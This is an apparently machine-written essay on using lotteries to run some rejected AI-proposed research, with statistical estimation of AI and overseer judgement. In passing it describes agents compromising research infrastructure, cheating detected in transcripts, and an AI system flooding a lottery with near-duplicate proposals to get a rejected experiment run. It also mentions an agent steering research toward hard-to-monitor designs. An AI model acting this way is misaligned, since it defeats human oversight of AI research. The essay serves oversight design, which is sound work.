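# Randomized approval of AI-proposed research directions and its safety and compute costs

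## The problem of research proposals that are rejected and never tested

Randomized approval is a method for checking how well an AI system chooses research and how well its human overseers choose among its ideas. The AI system proposes experiments, the overseers approve some and reject the rest, and a lottery picks a small share of the rejected proposals to run anyway. Without the lottery, nobody finds out whether a rejected idea would have worked, so nobody can tell how good the AI system's ideas are overall or how many good ones the overseers rejected. Lenders, courts and hospitals also lack outcomes for the options they reject, and much of the relevant theory comes from research on those settings.

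### Where people can still say no

An AI research agent is a language model with tools to act on its own suggestions. It writes code, starts training runs, reads the results and decides what to try next. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), researchers gave nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace, a shared forum and a server that scored each idea. They gave each copy only a deliberately vague direction to pursue. They called these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs), where alignment means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built AARs that search the literature, propose a training method, train a model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and then try to beat their last score. A person hardly needs to approve each experiment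 when the experiments are that small. Approval matters more in larger projects, where the hard part is deciding what to run next and which directions to abandon. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, argues that no agent can derive such choices from the score it is trying to raise.

People inside the companies still make most of these choices. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up or pause it. Very little of what the company's coding agents write is high-level planning. By November 2026, Udinmwen (2026) had reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, though the company still called humans central to the work.

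The agents' part is growing, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates more and more of AI development to AI. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). "Led" means that agents did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected course and approved the output.

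Pistillo and colleagues separate two kinds of decision that could pass to agents. Direction-setting means choosing research questions and experiments. Authorization means approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if the decision were wrong, such as a costly training run or a weakening of oversight. Overseers can refuse at either point, and some research systems place the veto elsewhere. *NORA* (2026) describes an agent for spatial data science that stops for a person's decision on the idea, dataset and method, although its designers could have let the model choose. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent chooses its own question. A human approves the instructions for each run and would rule on any request for permission, but the agent made no such requests in the evaluation runs.

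Call any research direction or experiment that an AI system asks to pursue a proposal, and the people who approve or reject it overseers.

### Selective labels

A rejected proposal produces no result, which distorts any attempt to score either the people or the machine from past records. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty and used bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. The label, meaning the recorded outcome of a case, therefore exists only for released defendants, who are not a random sample because a judge picked them.

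Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, writes this down compactly. Let t = 1 if the decision-maker accepts a case and t = 0 otherwise. Let y = 1 if the case turns out well and y = 0 if it turns out badly, and let c, a number between 0 and 1, set the cost of failure relative to the gain from success. The reward is then

t(y − c),

which comes to 1 − c for an accepted case that succeeds, −c for an accepted case that fails, and zero for a rejection. The zero is a convention. A rejection may well have cost something, but nobody observes y when t = 0, and Wei calls the cost "unknowable".

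Outcomes are missing only for the cases that humans refuse. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. If loan officers had accepted an applicant whom the system would have refused, the company could use repayment data to check which decision was better. If they had refused an applicant whom the system would have accepted, there was no loan and therefore no repayment data. D'Amour sets out a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues and shows that the gap between the best and worst case for such a system is proportional to the share of all cases that the humans refused and the system would have accepted.

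This problem is especially severe for AI-proposed research. Proposing a direction is in effect endorsing it, so every rejection is a disagreement between the overseers and the AI system. If overseers reject 70% of proposals, then 70% of the system's choices go unchecked. The overseers' rejections go unchecked too, because only approved proposals produce results.

People have looked for easier ways to handle missing outcomes than running the rejected cases. The crudest is to count every case with an unobserved outcome as a failure. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with this approach, using data from 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. The relevant outcome is missing for 1,429 of them, for example because doctors withdrew life support and the patient died. A model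 that treats those deaths as proof that recovery was impossible largely learns to predict when doctors will withdraw life support.

Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. In the same study, three to five clinicians estimated each such patient's chance of recovery under continued treatment, and Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as beliefs, not outcomes. Something similar already happens with AI research. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a human researcher had gone somewhat off course and asked Claude models for a next step. A judge, also a Claude model, then compared each suggestion with the step the human had taken. Saanya Ojha reports in *The Capitalist's Conscience* that the judge preferred the model's step 51% of the time for a model tested in November 2025 and 64% for one tested in April 2026. Such comparisons take few resources and may well be informative,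 but they remain guesses about experiments that nobody ran, and a judge from the same model family may have the same blind spots as the proposer.

Statistical methods can partly solve this problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. It starts with the cases that the most lenient judge released, has the algorithm remove the ones it considers riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compares the failure rates. This requires no guess about missing outcomes, but it can only assess an algorithm that is stricter than the most lenient human. It therefore can't show whether the AI proposals that every overseer rejects are any good. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this setting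 even if no relevant factor is missing from the data. One plausible reason is that experts agree with each other. If all overseers reject a certain kind of proposal, there is no approved proposal of that kind from which to extrapolate.

The gap can also perpetuate itself. Wei cites a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that a fixed accept-or-reject rule may keep later rules, trained on the data it produces, from performing as well as they could, whereas a rule that sometimes accepts cases of every kind makes it possible to learn the best rule. Overseers who wrongly reject a line of research will likewise never see the evidence that they were wrong, because the research won't be done.

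### Track record and autonomy

The scores matter because a company deciding how much research an AI system may do unsupervised will probably look at how the system's earlier proposals turned out. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose how much compute agents may spend on experiments without human approval. They do not propose that agents earn a larger allowance through results, but past results are an obvious thing for a company to consider, alongside safety tests.

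A track record built under supervision reflects both the AI system's ideas and the overseers' choices among them. With greater autonomy, the system also runs the proposals that overseers would have stopped, so its expected success rate is that of all its proposals. The company cannot easily reproduce the overseers' selection in software, because human decision-makers may rely on what D'Amour calls "intangibles", considerations that nobody recorded.

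Overseers may also make the opposite error and turn down good ideas because they are unfamiliar. Anthropic suggests that agents able to run many cheap experiments might succeed in directions that researchers with good taste would have given up on. If that is right, the approved proposals could understate what the AI system can do, and the company would be holding it back without anyone being able to see what was lost. I know of no way to tell from the approved proposals alone which error is larger.

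Published success rates have the same limitation. OpenAI's success rates for its coding agents cover tasks that researchers chose to give them and whose outcome the company could establish. Humans also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are reasonable measures of how useful the agents are to researchers, but weak evidence about how the agents would do with ideas that no researcher would have let them pursue.

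Overseers can also fail by approving too much. *Atria Dawn* (2026), discussing AI that takes over its own development, warns that people may end up as reviewers who can only say "yes". Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. They suggest adding deliberately flawed proposals to the queue and counting how many the overseers override. This is a good test for mistaken approvals, but it cannot reveal mistaken rejections, because nobody knows whether a rejected proposal was good until it is run.

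### How randomized approval works

Overseers review proposals as usual. They place rejected proposals that are too dangerous to run in the excluded set, and the other rejected proposals form the eligible pool. The company sets each eligible proposal's chance of being run, called its approval probability, and then uses a random number generator to draw from the pool. The exploration rate is the share of the pool that the company runs this way. The company judges the drawn proposals by the same standard of success as those the overseers approved.

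Because the proposals were drawn at random, they resemble the pool they came from, up to sampling error, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. If some proposals were more likely to be drawn than others, the analyst can correct for this by weighting, since the probabilities are known.

If someone chose which rejected proposals to test, the results would not show how good the rejected proposals are overall. The AI system could choose the ones it rates most highly, but if it has any judgement at all, their success rate would be too optimistic an estimate for the rest of the pool. The overseers could instead choose the proposals they almost approved. That would help them decide whether to lower the bar a little, but it would leave untested the ideas they dismissed out of hand, which is where I would expect a shared blind spot to be. Either choice may be a good use of compute. A company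 can also build such preferences into the lottery by giving the system's favourites or the overseers' near misses a higher approval probability, provided every eligible proposal keeps some chance.

Teams also have to make a serious attempt at the proposals approved at random. The framework D'Amour describes assumes that an outcome depends on the decision and not on how someone reached it. If a team knows a proposal was picked by lottery and tests it half-heartedly, the proposal may fail because of the team's lack of effort rather than a flaw in the idea.

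Randomized approval suits proposals rejected for lack of promise, because running the experiment tests whether the rejection was right. When a proposal is rejected because it could do harm, running the experiment may cause that harm. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down its model-training service and paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. It did so for safety, without judging whether the research was promising, so restarting a random tenth of those runs to see how they turned out would have been absurd.

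A proposal may look both unpromising and risky, so before the draw, overseers need to record why they rejected it. They may still miss a hazard. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an agent that steers research towards AI designs that are hard to monitor. Overseers could easily mistake a proposal from such an agent for one that is merely unpromising.

### An example with 1,000 proposals

In an invented example, an AI system makes 1,000 proposals. Overseers approve 300, the company runs them all, and 120 succeed. The overseers reject the other 700 and exclude 100 of these as hazardous, leaving 600 eligible for random approval. The company draws 60 of them at random, so each has a one-in-ten chance of approval. It runs all 60, and nine succeed.

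| Proposals | Number | Run | Successes | Success rate among those run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Rejected, eligible for the draw | 600 | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Rejected, excluded as hazardous | 100 | 0 | none observed | unknown |

The 40% figure covers only the AI system's proposals that the overseers picked. Without randomized approval, the company would have no other figure and would be tempted to treat this one as the system's track record. The 15% figure is an estimate for the 600 eligible proposals that the overseers rejected. It comes from a random sample of 60, and a different sample would probably have given a somewhat different number.

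These figures suggest that the overseers' judgement is useful, since the proposals they picked succeeded more than twice as often as the ones they rejected. They also rejected ideas that work, nine of them in a sample of 60. Neither percentage is the success rate to expect if the AI system ran all its proposals unsupervised. Estimating that rate requires combining the two groups and making an assumption about the 100 hazardous proposals that nobody ran.

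## What a random draw can estimate, and how precisely

In the example with 1,000 proposals, the company ran all 300 approved proposals but only 60 of the 600 eligible rejected ones. Pooling the results gives 129 successes in 360 runs, or 35.8%. This overstates how well the AI system would do if the company ran all 900 non-hazardous proposals, because the overseers' picks make up five-sixths of the runs but only a third of the proposals. The company can correct this by counting each drawn proposal ten times, since it drew one in ten. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general version of this correction in 1952, for surveys in which some members of the population are more likely than others to be sampled.

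### Weighting by approval probability

Number the eligible proposals, and let yᵢ be 1 if proposal i would succeed when run and 0 if it would fail. Let πᵢ be its approval probability, and let Rᵢ be 1 if the lottery picks it and 0 otherwise. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of successes in the pool is

T = Σ Rᵢyᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over every eligible proposal. A proposal that the lottery passes over has Rᵢ = 0 and adds nothing, so nobody needs to know its outcome. A drawn proposal that succeeds adds 1/πᵢ, which is 10 if its chance was one in ten. This is inverse probability weighting.

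An estimate is unbiased if its average over all the draws the lottery could produce equals the true value. Here only Rᵢ is random, and its average is πᵢ. The average of each term is therefore πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ, and these averages add up to the true number of successes. The proof doesn't depend on why some research works or how overseers think.

The estimate needs the right probabilities. If a proposal's real chance of selection was 5% and the company recorded 10%, its term would average half of what it should. Every proposal the estimate covers must also have a chance above zero, a condition that *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) calls first-order design positivity. The 100 hazardous proposals have no chance of selection, so the estimate covers only the other 900.

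Approved proposals have a probability of 1 and count once, which gives 120 successes. The nine successes among the drawn proposals count ten times each, which gives 9/0.1 = 90. The total is 210 of 900, or 23.3%.

The same numbers give the share of workable ideas that the overseers approve, which is 120 of 210, or 57%. The payments company Stripe has used this method to estimate the share of fraud that its filter catches. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains the method with made-up figures. The filter would block 100,000 payments, but Stripe lets a random 5% of them through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraud. Each of the 4,000 represents 20 payments that the filter would block, for an estimated 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds get past the filter, so it catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

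The weighting also works when approval probabilities differ, for instance when expensive runs have a lower chance of approval. Stripe released borderline payments often and obvious frauds almost never. But very small probabilities make estimates unstable. A payment released with a chance of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, and Manapat found that single payments like this made Stripe's 90-day figures jump as they entered and left the window. If overseers' least favourite proposals had a 1% chance of being run, one success among them would add 100 to the estimate. Estimates would still be right on average, but any single one could be far off.

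### The margin of error

For a draw of n proposals from a pool of N, all with the same chance, Ghojogh, Ghojogh and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods*, give the variance of the estimated success rate as

(1 − n/N) × s²/n,

where s² measures how much outcomes vary within the pool. With nine successes in 60, s² is about 0.13. The square root of the variance is the standard error, about 4.4 percentage points here. Without the first factor, the finite-population correction, it would be 4.6 points. The correction reflects the fact that the company already knows the outcome for a tenth of the pool.

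A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the success rate in the eligible pool is probably between 6% and 24%. That would be 38 to 142 successes among the 600, and the overseers' share of workable ideas could be between 46% and 76%. The overall rate is less uncertain because the company ran every approved proposal. Its standard error is 2.9 points, which gives an interval of roughly 18% to 29%. Sixty runs are enough to show that 35.8% is wrong, but not to tell whether overseers reject a quarter of the workable ideas or half of them.

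Maharaj (2025), in *Estimation for One Population*, gives the formula for working backwards from a desired margin E to the number of draws:

n₀ = z²p(1 − p)/E², and n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N),

where p is a first guess at the success rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a margin of five points and a guess of 15%, n₀ is 196 and n comes to 148, about a quarter of the pool. A company with no idea what to expect should use p = 0.5, which raises the number to 235.

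| Eligible pool | Draws needed for a five-point margin | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 47 | 78% |
| 600 | 148 | 25% |
| 6,000 | 190 | 3% |

Precision depends mostly on the number of runs and much less on the fraction of the pool they represent. A laboratory whose agents make thousands of small proposals can get a good estimate from a small exploration rate. One with 60 large proposals would have to run most of them. (Whether the rate should change as results come in is a separate question.)

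The way the company conducts the lottery also matters a little. It could toss a weighted coin for each proposal, but then the number of runs would vary by chance, and the standard error in the example would be 4.7 points. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) recommends fixing the number of draws in advance to avoid this. Sorting the pool into groups first and drawing from each in proportion to its size can also help, especially if the groups' success rates differ a lot. Suppose that 200 of the 600 proposals are near misses that succeed 30% of the time, and the other 400 succeed 7.5% of the time. Sampling the two groups separately takes very little work and lowers the standard error modestly, to 4.2 points.

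Taking every tenth proposal on a list from a random starting point is less wise. Each proposal still has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn, so the estimated success rate is unbiased. But the company can't get an unbiased estimate of its margin of error unless every pair of proposals has some chance of being drawn together, and neighbours on the list have none.

These margins apply to the 900 proposals already made. Using the same rate to forecast the next 900 adds sampling error, which raises the standard error to a little over three points, and assumes that neither the AI system nor its overseers have changed. That assumption may well fail when a company replaces its model every few months. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes a similar problem for software companies that use automated tests alone to decide whether to release product changes. If the tests stop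 predicting how users respond, nobody notices, because the company no longer measures the response to those changes. Schultzberg proposes sending a random fraction of product changes to a full experiment for as long as the tests are in use.

### Rare breakthroughs

A success rate counts all successes equally. In research, though, a few results may be worth more than all the others combined, and a small lottery provides very little information about those few.

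Suppose that three of the 600 eligible proposals would be breakthroughs. The chance that a draw of 60 misses all three is

(540/600) × (539/599) × (538/598) ≈ 0.73,

which leaves a 27% chance of catching at least one. An even chance takes about 124 draws and a 90% chance about 321, more than half the pool. Finding none is weak evidence that there are none. Even if the pool held 27 breakthroughs, a draw of 60 would miss them all about one time in 20.

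Weighting successes by value doesn't help. If a breakthrough is worth 100 ordinary successes, the pool, with 87 ordinary successes and three breakthroughs, is worth 387. A typical draw that misses the breakthroughs gives an estimate of about 87, while one that includes a single breakthrough gives about 1,087, because the breakthrough counts ten times. The estimate is unbiased, but no draw is likely to give a value close to 387. A company that cares mainly about breakthroughs could give a higher approval probability to proposals with a large possible payoff, if anyone can recognise them beforehand. It should not rely heavily on the average value of a few dozen random runs.

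### Verdicts, judges and effort

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the outcomes yᵢ are known. In practice, people and machines produce them, and each mistake about a drawn proposal's outcome is multiplied by ten in the estimate.

Overseers need to record their verdicts before the draw. If they saw the 60 winners first, they might have second thoughts about the ten most promising and move those to the approved list. If five of those ten succeeded, the rejected sample would have four successes in 50 instead of nine in 60, and the overseers would look better than they are. Stripe stored the filter's original decision on each payment, the probability of release and the action taken, so analysts could later reconstruct both the verdict and the weight.

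The people who judge the results should not know which proposals came from the lottery. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) ran a randomized trial in which 133 reviewers assessed 19 machine-learning papers. Reviewers who learned that a paper had previously been rejected scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). The reviewers were mostly students, and experienced researchers may be less suggestible. But a judge who knows that a project was initially rejected has almost the same information as those reviewers did, and may have been the one who rejected it.

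Medical trials show the opposite bias: assessors who know which patients got the new treatment tend to favour it. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence for this as moderately certain where the same trial used both blinded and unblinded assessors. The effect seems to depend on how much judgement the assessment involves. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, unblinded assessment exaggerated odds ratios for subjective yes-or-no outcomes by about 36% in one study, but made almost no difference in an analysis that combined subjective and objective outcomes. So blinding matters a great deal when a panel decides whether a finding is interesting, and less when a script computes the score. Blinding won't be perfect in either case, because rejected proposals may look strange enough for judges to guess where they came from.

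Equal effort is harder to arrange, since whoever runs the experiment can often tell what kind of project it is. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that unequal attention from staff biases outcomes and that no later analysis can reliably correct this. The amount of iteration alone can decide whether an idea looks good. When Anthropic had agents search for ways to make a small model less deceptive, the best methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while proposals by six human researchers closed 20%. In one run the AI system made more than 150 attempts. The humans could not revise their submissions, and Anthropic cautions against a direct comparison. A lottery in which approved projects get 150 attempts and randomly drawn ones get one would produce the same kind of gap. The company should fix in advance the compute budget, number of attempts and waiting time before judgement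 for both groups.

### Near-duplicates

AI agents tend to propose similar research ideas. Anthropic reports that its agents used one published technique in 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine agents in parallel without assigning each a different direction, and the agents soon converged on a few approaches. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each count as novel compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

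This matters because each entry in the lottery has its own chance of being drawn. A single proposal has a 10% chance of being run, but if an AI system submits 50 variants of it among the 600, the chance that at least one is run is above 99%. A system could do this deliberately to get a rejected experiment run, or have the same effect unintentionally by submitting repetitive proposals. Duplicates also distort the track record. If the 50 variants all work, one good idea accounts for more than half of the pool's 90 successes. The estimate would still be correct for the 600 entries, but it would be a poor guide to how many different good ideas the AI system has.

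Stripe had the same problem with fraudsters who try a stolen card ten times in a row. Manapat solved it by treating the whole checkout session as one event and releasing or blocking all of it. For research, this means merging near-duplicate proposals before review and giving each group one verdict and one ticket. The AI system could nominate the version to run, as long as it does so before the draw. Approved proposals need to be merged the same way, or one success rate would be per group and the other per proposal.

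Comparing the text or code of proposals won't find all the duplicates. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 500 rounds of editing training code. The edits looked as varied at the end as at the start, but the number of distinct kinds of idea fell by 50% to 70%. The paper's filter turns a one-sentence description of each edit's purpose into a vector and discards edits too close to any of the last 200 accepted ones. An agent that writes its own descriptions could disguise a repeat, so a person or a separate model should write them. The cut-off is a judgement call, because a loose one lets duplicates through and a strict one merges ideas that differ in the detail that makes one of them work.

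### When nobody can reliably judge success

Under these conditions, the estimate is unbiased for the number of proposals that the judges would call successful. That number may differ from the number that really succeeded, and for much alignment research, determining whether a proposal succeeded may be harder than estimating what the judges would say.

An ordinary, moderately unreliable judge already does a lot of damage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by its sensitivity q₁, the chance that it recognises a real success, and its specificity q₀, the chance that it recognises a failure. If the true success rate is θ, the measured rate will on average be

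θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀).

When real successes are rare, the measured rate is too high because the judge sees many failures and passes some by mistake. In the example, if q₁ and q₀ are both 90%, the measured 15% among the rejected proposals corresponds to a true rate of about 6%, or 38 successes instead of 90. More than half of those 90 apparent successes were the judge's mistakes. Among the approved proposals, the measured 40% corresponds to 37.5%. The overall rate falls from 23.3% to 16.7%, and the share of workable ideas that the overseers approved rises from 57% to 75%.

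A judge whose accuracy differs between the two groups is even worse. In an example by Schultzberg, a real improvement of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points because the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise good results from the new version. Collecting more data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

If q₀ and q₁ are known, solving the formula for θ removes the error. Lee and colleagues estimate them from cases that humans have also labelled, though they treat the human labels as the truth. About 200 such cases can be enough for an interval narrower than ten points.

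*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that for alignment research this is often a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely deploy a powerful AI system in a dangerous situation to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and then have to judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be especially hard to catch. Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that humans don't notice, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging over 60 or even 600 runs doesn't remove these errors.

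There is already some evidence that the choice of test can decide the label. A method found by Wen and colleagues' agents closed 78% of the performance gap in a small-scale experiment, but on a production model it yielded half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that their own adaptation was at fault, so a good idea may have been mislabelled. In the study by He and colleagues, agents had gained 2.0 to 2.6 times as much by round 300 on the score they were optimising as on separate tests. A company can limit this by labelling proposals with a test that the agent never sees while working. It also has to watch for cheating. In Anthropic's study, a monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. At that rate, one or two of the 60 drawn runs would be affected, and each false success would add ten to the estimate.

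Bowkis and colleagues' argument also gives a reason to randomize approval. They count choosing between research directions among the hard-to-supervise tasks, so overseers' rejections deserve checking as much as anything the AI system does. The lottery can check them where the outcome is measurable, such as whether a training method lowers the rate of a specific misbehaviour on unseen tests. For a proposal whose value lies in a new concept or a theoretical argument, it may only compare the overseers' opinion with the later opinion of the judges, who may share the same blind spots. Companies would do better to report the two kinds of proposal separately than to combine them in one success rate.

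Some calibration may be possible even for the second kind. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, so the answers are known but the model hasn't seen them. Judges who don't know the answers could grade AI work on these problems, and their error rates could be used in the correction by Lee and colleagues. This assumes that judges are about as accurate on open questions as on settled ones. They may well be less accurate on open questions, because the problems humans have already solved are likely to be those whose solutions humans can check.

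## How large the random fraction should be, and when it should shrink

A company can calculate how many rejected proposals it must run for a given margin of error, but that calculation doesn't include how useful the runs are. The overseers rejected these proposals because they expected little from them, and they may well be right about most. Each random run therefore uses resources that could have gone to a more promising proposal, though it also produces information that may improve later decisions. Statisticians call this the tradeoff between exploration (trying something to learn about it) and exploitation (doing what already looks best).

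### When to give up on a kind of proposal

Wei works out the best balance in a simple case. As before, an approved success earns 1 − c, an approved failure earns −c, and a rejection earns nothing. A run has a positive expected return only if its chance of success, p, is greater than c. If a company knew p for some kind of proposal, it would approve all proposals of that kind or none. But it doesn't know p, and it can learn about p only by approving some of them.

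Suppose the company has run n proposals of this kind, a share p̂ of which succeeded, and that it discounts rewards by a factor γ for each proposal further in the future. The value of its position is then

V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ[ p̂ × V(after a success) + (1 − p̂) × V(after a failure) ], 0 }.

The term p̂ − c is the expected value of the next run alone. The term in square brackets is the value of continuing after one more result, and the zero is the value of stopping.

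Suppose c = 0.3, γ = 0.95, and one of four runs has succeeded so far. The next run would lose 0.05 on average. But it has a one-in-four chance of success, which would raise the estimated success rate to two in five. Further runs would then earn 0.1 each on average, or 2 in total after discounting. The next run is worth at least −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25 × 2, or about 0.43, so the company should go ahead.

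Now suppose 50 of 200 runs have succeeded. The estimate is still 25% and the expected loss is still 0.05, but one more result will hardly change the estimate. Even if the next run revealed the true success rate, that knowledge would be worth only about 0.01, because the rate is very unlikely to be above 30%. The company should stop, since the expected loss is larger than that.

This is why the threshold rises as labels accumulate. Wei proves that the lowest estimate at which the company should continue never falls as n grows, and that it approaches c. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the result to several kinds of proposal, each with its own threshold. Giving up is permanent in this model because the estimate can't change without new runs, so a few unlucky results can end a good line of research. A company that discounts the future accepts that risk because the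 benefit of finding out whether the research is good would come too late.

Wei proves that if the company instead cares about its average reward over an endless future, the best policies always keep some chance of approval, whatever the results so far. A finite number of failed runs doesn't change that average, but wrongly giving up on a good kind of proposal lowers it permanently. The theorem doesn't determine how large the chance should be, and even approving everything satisfies it. Wei also sketches a more sensible policy, in which the number of exploratory runs grows without limit but more slowly than the number of proposals. If the number of exploratory runs were the square root of the number of proposals, the company would explore 100 of its first 10,000 proposals and 1,000 of its first million, so the share would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

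Discounting probably describes an AI company better, because results about one model lose much of their value when the next one replaces it. But in Wei's model, information has value only if it changes which proposals the company approves later. A company that uses the track record to decide on the AI's autonomy also needs to know how often rejected proposals succeed, even if it will go on rejecting them. It therefore has a reason to continue the lottery after Wei's discounted policy would have stopped.

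The discounted policy also uses no randomness, which works because all proposals of the same kind are interchangeable in the model. Real proposals of the same kind are never fully interchangeable, and a lottery protects against differences that nobody recorded.

### How far below the bar to explore

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, study a decision-maker who scores every case and approves those above a cut-off, which depends on the typical scores of good and bad cases. They prove that someone who learns only from approved cases will overestimate both typical scores, however much data comes in. Approved cases all have high scores, so the typical good case among them scores higher than the typical good case overall. Overseers who learned only from approved proposals would think that good proposals nearly always score well. They might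 then raise the cut-off and see even fewer of the good proposals with low scores.

Approving low-scoring cases at random corrects the error, but if there is no lower limit, some of those cases will be hopeless. Yang and colleagues therefore propose bounded exploration. The decision-maker approves everything above the cut-off θ, a random fraction ε of the cases between θ and a floor LB, and nothing below the floor. The floor satisfies

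F(ω) − F(LB) = F(θ) − F(ω),

where F(x) is the estimated share of bad cases that score below x, and ω is a chosen reference point, such as the median bad case. If the cut-off is above 80% of bad cases and ω is the median, the floor is at the 20th percentile. Moving ω to the 60th percentile raises the floor to the 40th. If the estimates are right, half of the bad cases found between LB and θ will score below ω. If more than half do, the estimate of ω was too high and the method lowers it.

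Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the truth if the distribution of scores has a single peak and only one unknown parameter. In their simulations, exploring further below the cut-off led to fewer mistakes overall, but did worse when they gave more weight to mistakes further below the cut-off.

A floor makes sense for a company that mainly wants to know whether its bar is at the right level. It is less suitable for a track record, because proposals below the floor are never run, and the company could draw conclusions about them only by relying on the assumed shape of the distribution. Giving these proposals a low probability of approval instead of none would keep them in the estimate, but the ones that were run would have large weights.

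### Putting a number on the rate

Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback*, offer a way to calculate the rate. They derive a bound on how far the estimated distribution of scores is likely to be from the true one. Without exploration, the part of this bound that comes from rejected cases never shrinks, no matter how many approved cases accumulate. They then choose ε and the floor to maximise

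(bound without exploration − bound with exploration) − cost of exploration.

The cost of approving a bad case rises exponentially with its distance below the cut-off.

Their worked example simulates 8,000 initial scores, drawn from a bell curve with mean 7 and standard deviation 3, followed by 40,000 new cases. With a cut-off of 8 and a floor of 6, the best exploration rate is 11.75%. Rates below about 10% give a worse bound than no exploration. A rate of about 20% is nearly as good as approving every case between the floor and the cut-off.

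This example is not a reason for a company to adopt 11.75%, because the figure depends on an assumed cost function and on the number of cases. Roughly 10,000 of the 40,000 new cases score between 6 and 8, so 11.75% means about 1,200 approvals, whereas the same share of a pool of 600 would be about 70. The 10% minimum is partly a product of the proof, which adds an error term for each region it treats separately. A 5% lottery would still provide useful labels. The method is more useful than the number, because a company must state the value of better information and the losses from bad runs to use it.

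A company may find it easier to say how many failures it can tolerate. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, cap the expected share of failures among all approved cases and use any remaining room for exploration. In the example with 1,000 proposals, 180 of the 300 approved runs failed. If the company can accept failure in two-thirds of all runs, it can add 60 random ones even if they all fail, since 240 of 360 is two-thirds. Keswani and colleagues apply the cap in every round and criticise methods that explore only at the start, because a bank would be unlikely to accept huge losses in its first years. The cap limits failures, but it doesn't guarantee enough random runs to learn anything.

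A company could approve a larger fraction at random if each trial used less compute, for example by first running a pilot on a small model. In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) consider a similar approach, in which a bank offers a small loan before a large one, or an employer offers an internship. Some bad candidates pass the easier test, so the decision-maker learns more slowly. The total cost can still be lower, especially if most candidates are bad and the easier test catches many of them. But they assume that good candidates always pass the easier test, which is doubtful for research. Some ideas work only at scale, and a company that relied on pilots would wrongly label some of those as failures.

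### Fixed, falling and adaptive rates

The simplest policy is to keep the rate constant. Suppose overseers reject 600 eligible proposals each quarter, 15% of which would succeed, and the company has a budget of 240 random runs a year. At a fixed rate of 10%, it runs 60 per quarter, and each quarter's estimate of the success rate has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. If it instead starts at 20% and cuts the rate to 10%, 6.7% and 3.3% in the following quarters, the standard error is 2.9 points in the first quarter but 7.9 in the last. The estimate for the whole year is also slightly worse, at 2.7 points compared with 2.2. A falling rate is a good choice if the company needs an answer early and expects the pool of rejected proposals to stay the same, but a poor one if it needs to know how good the latest proposals are.

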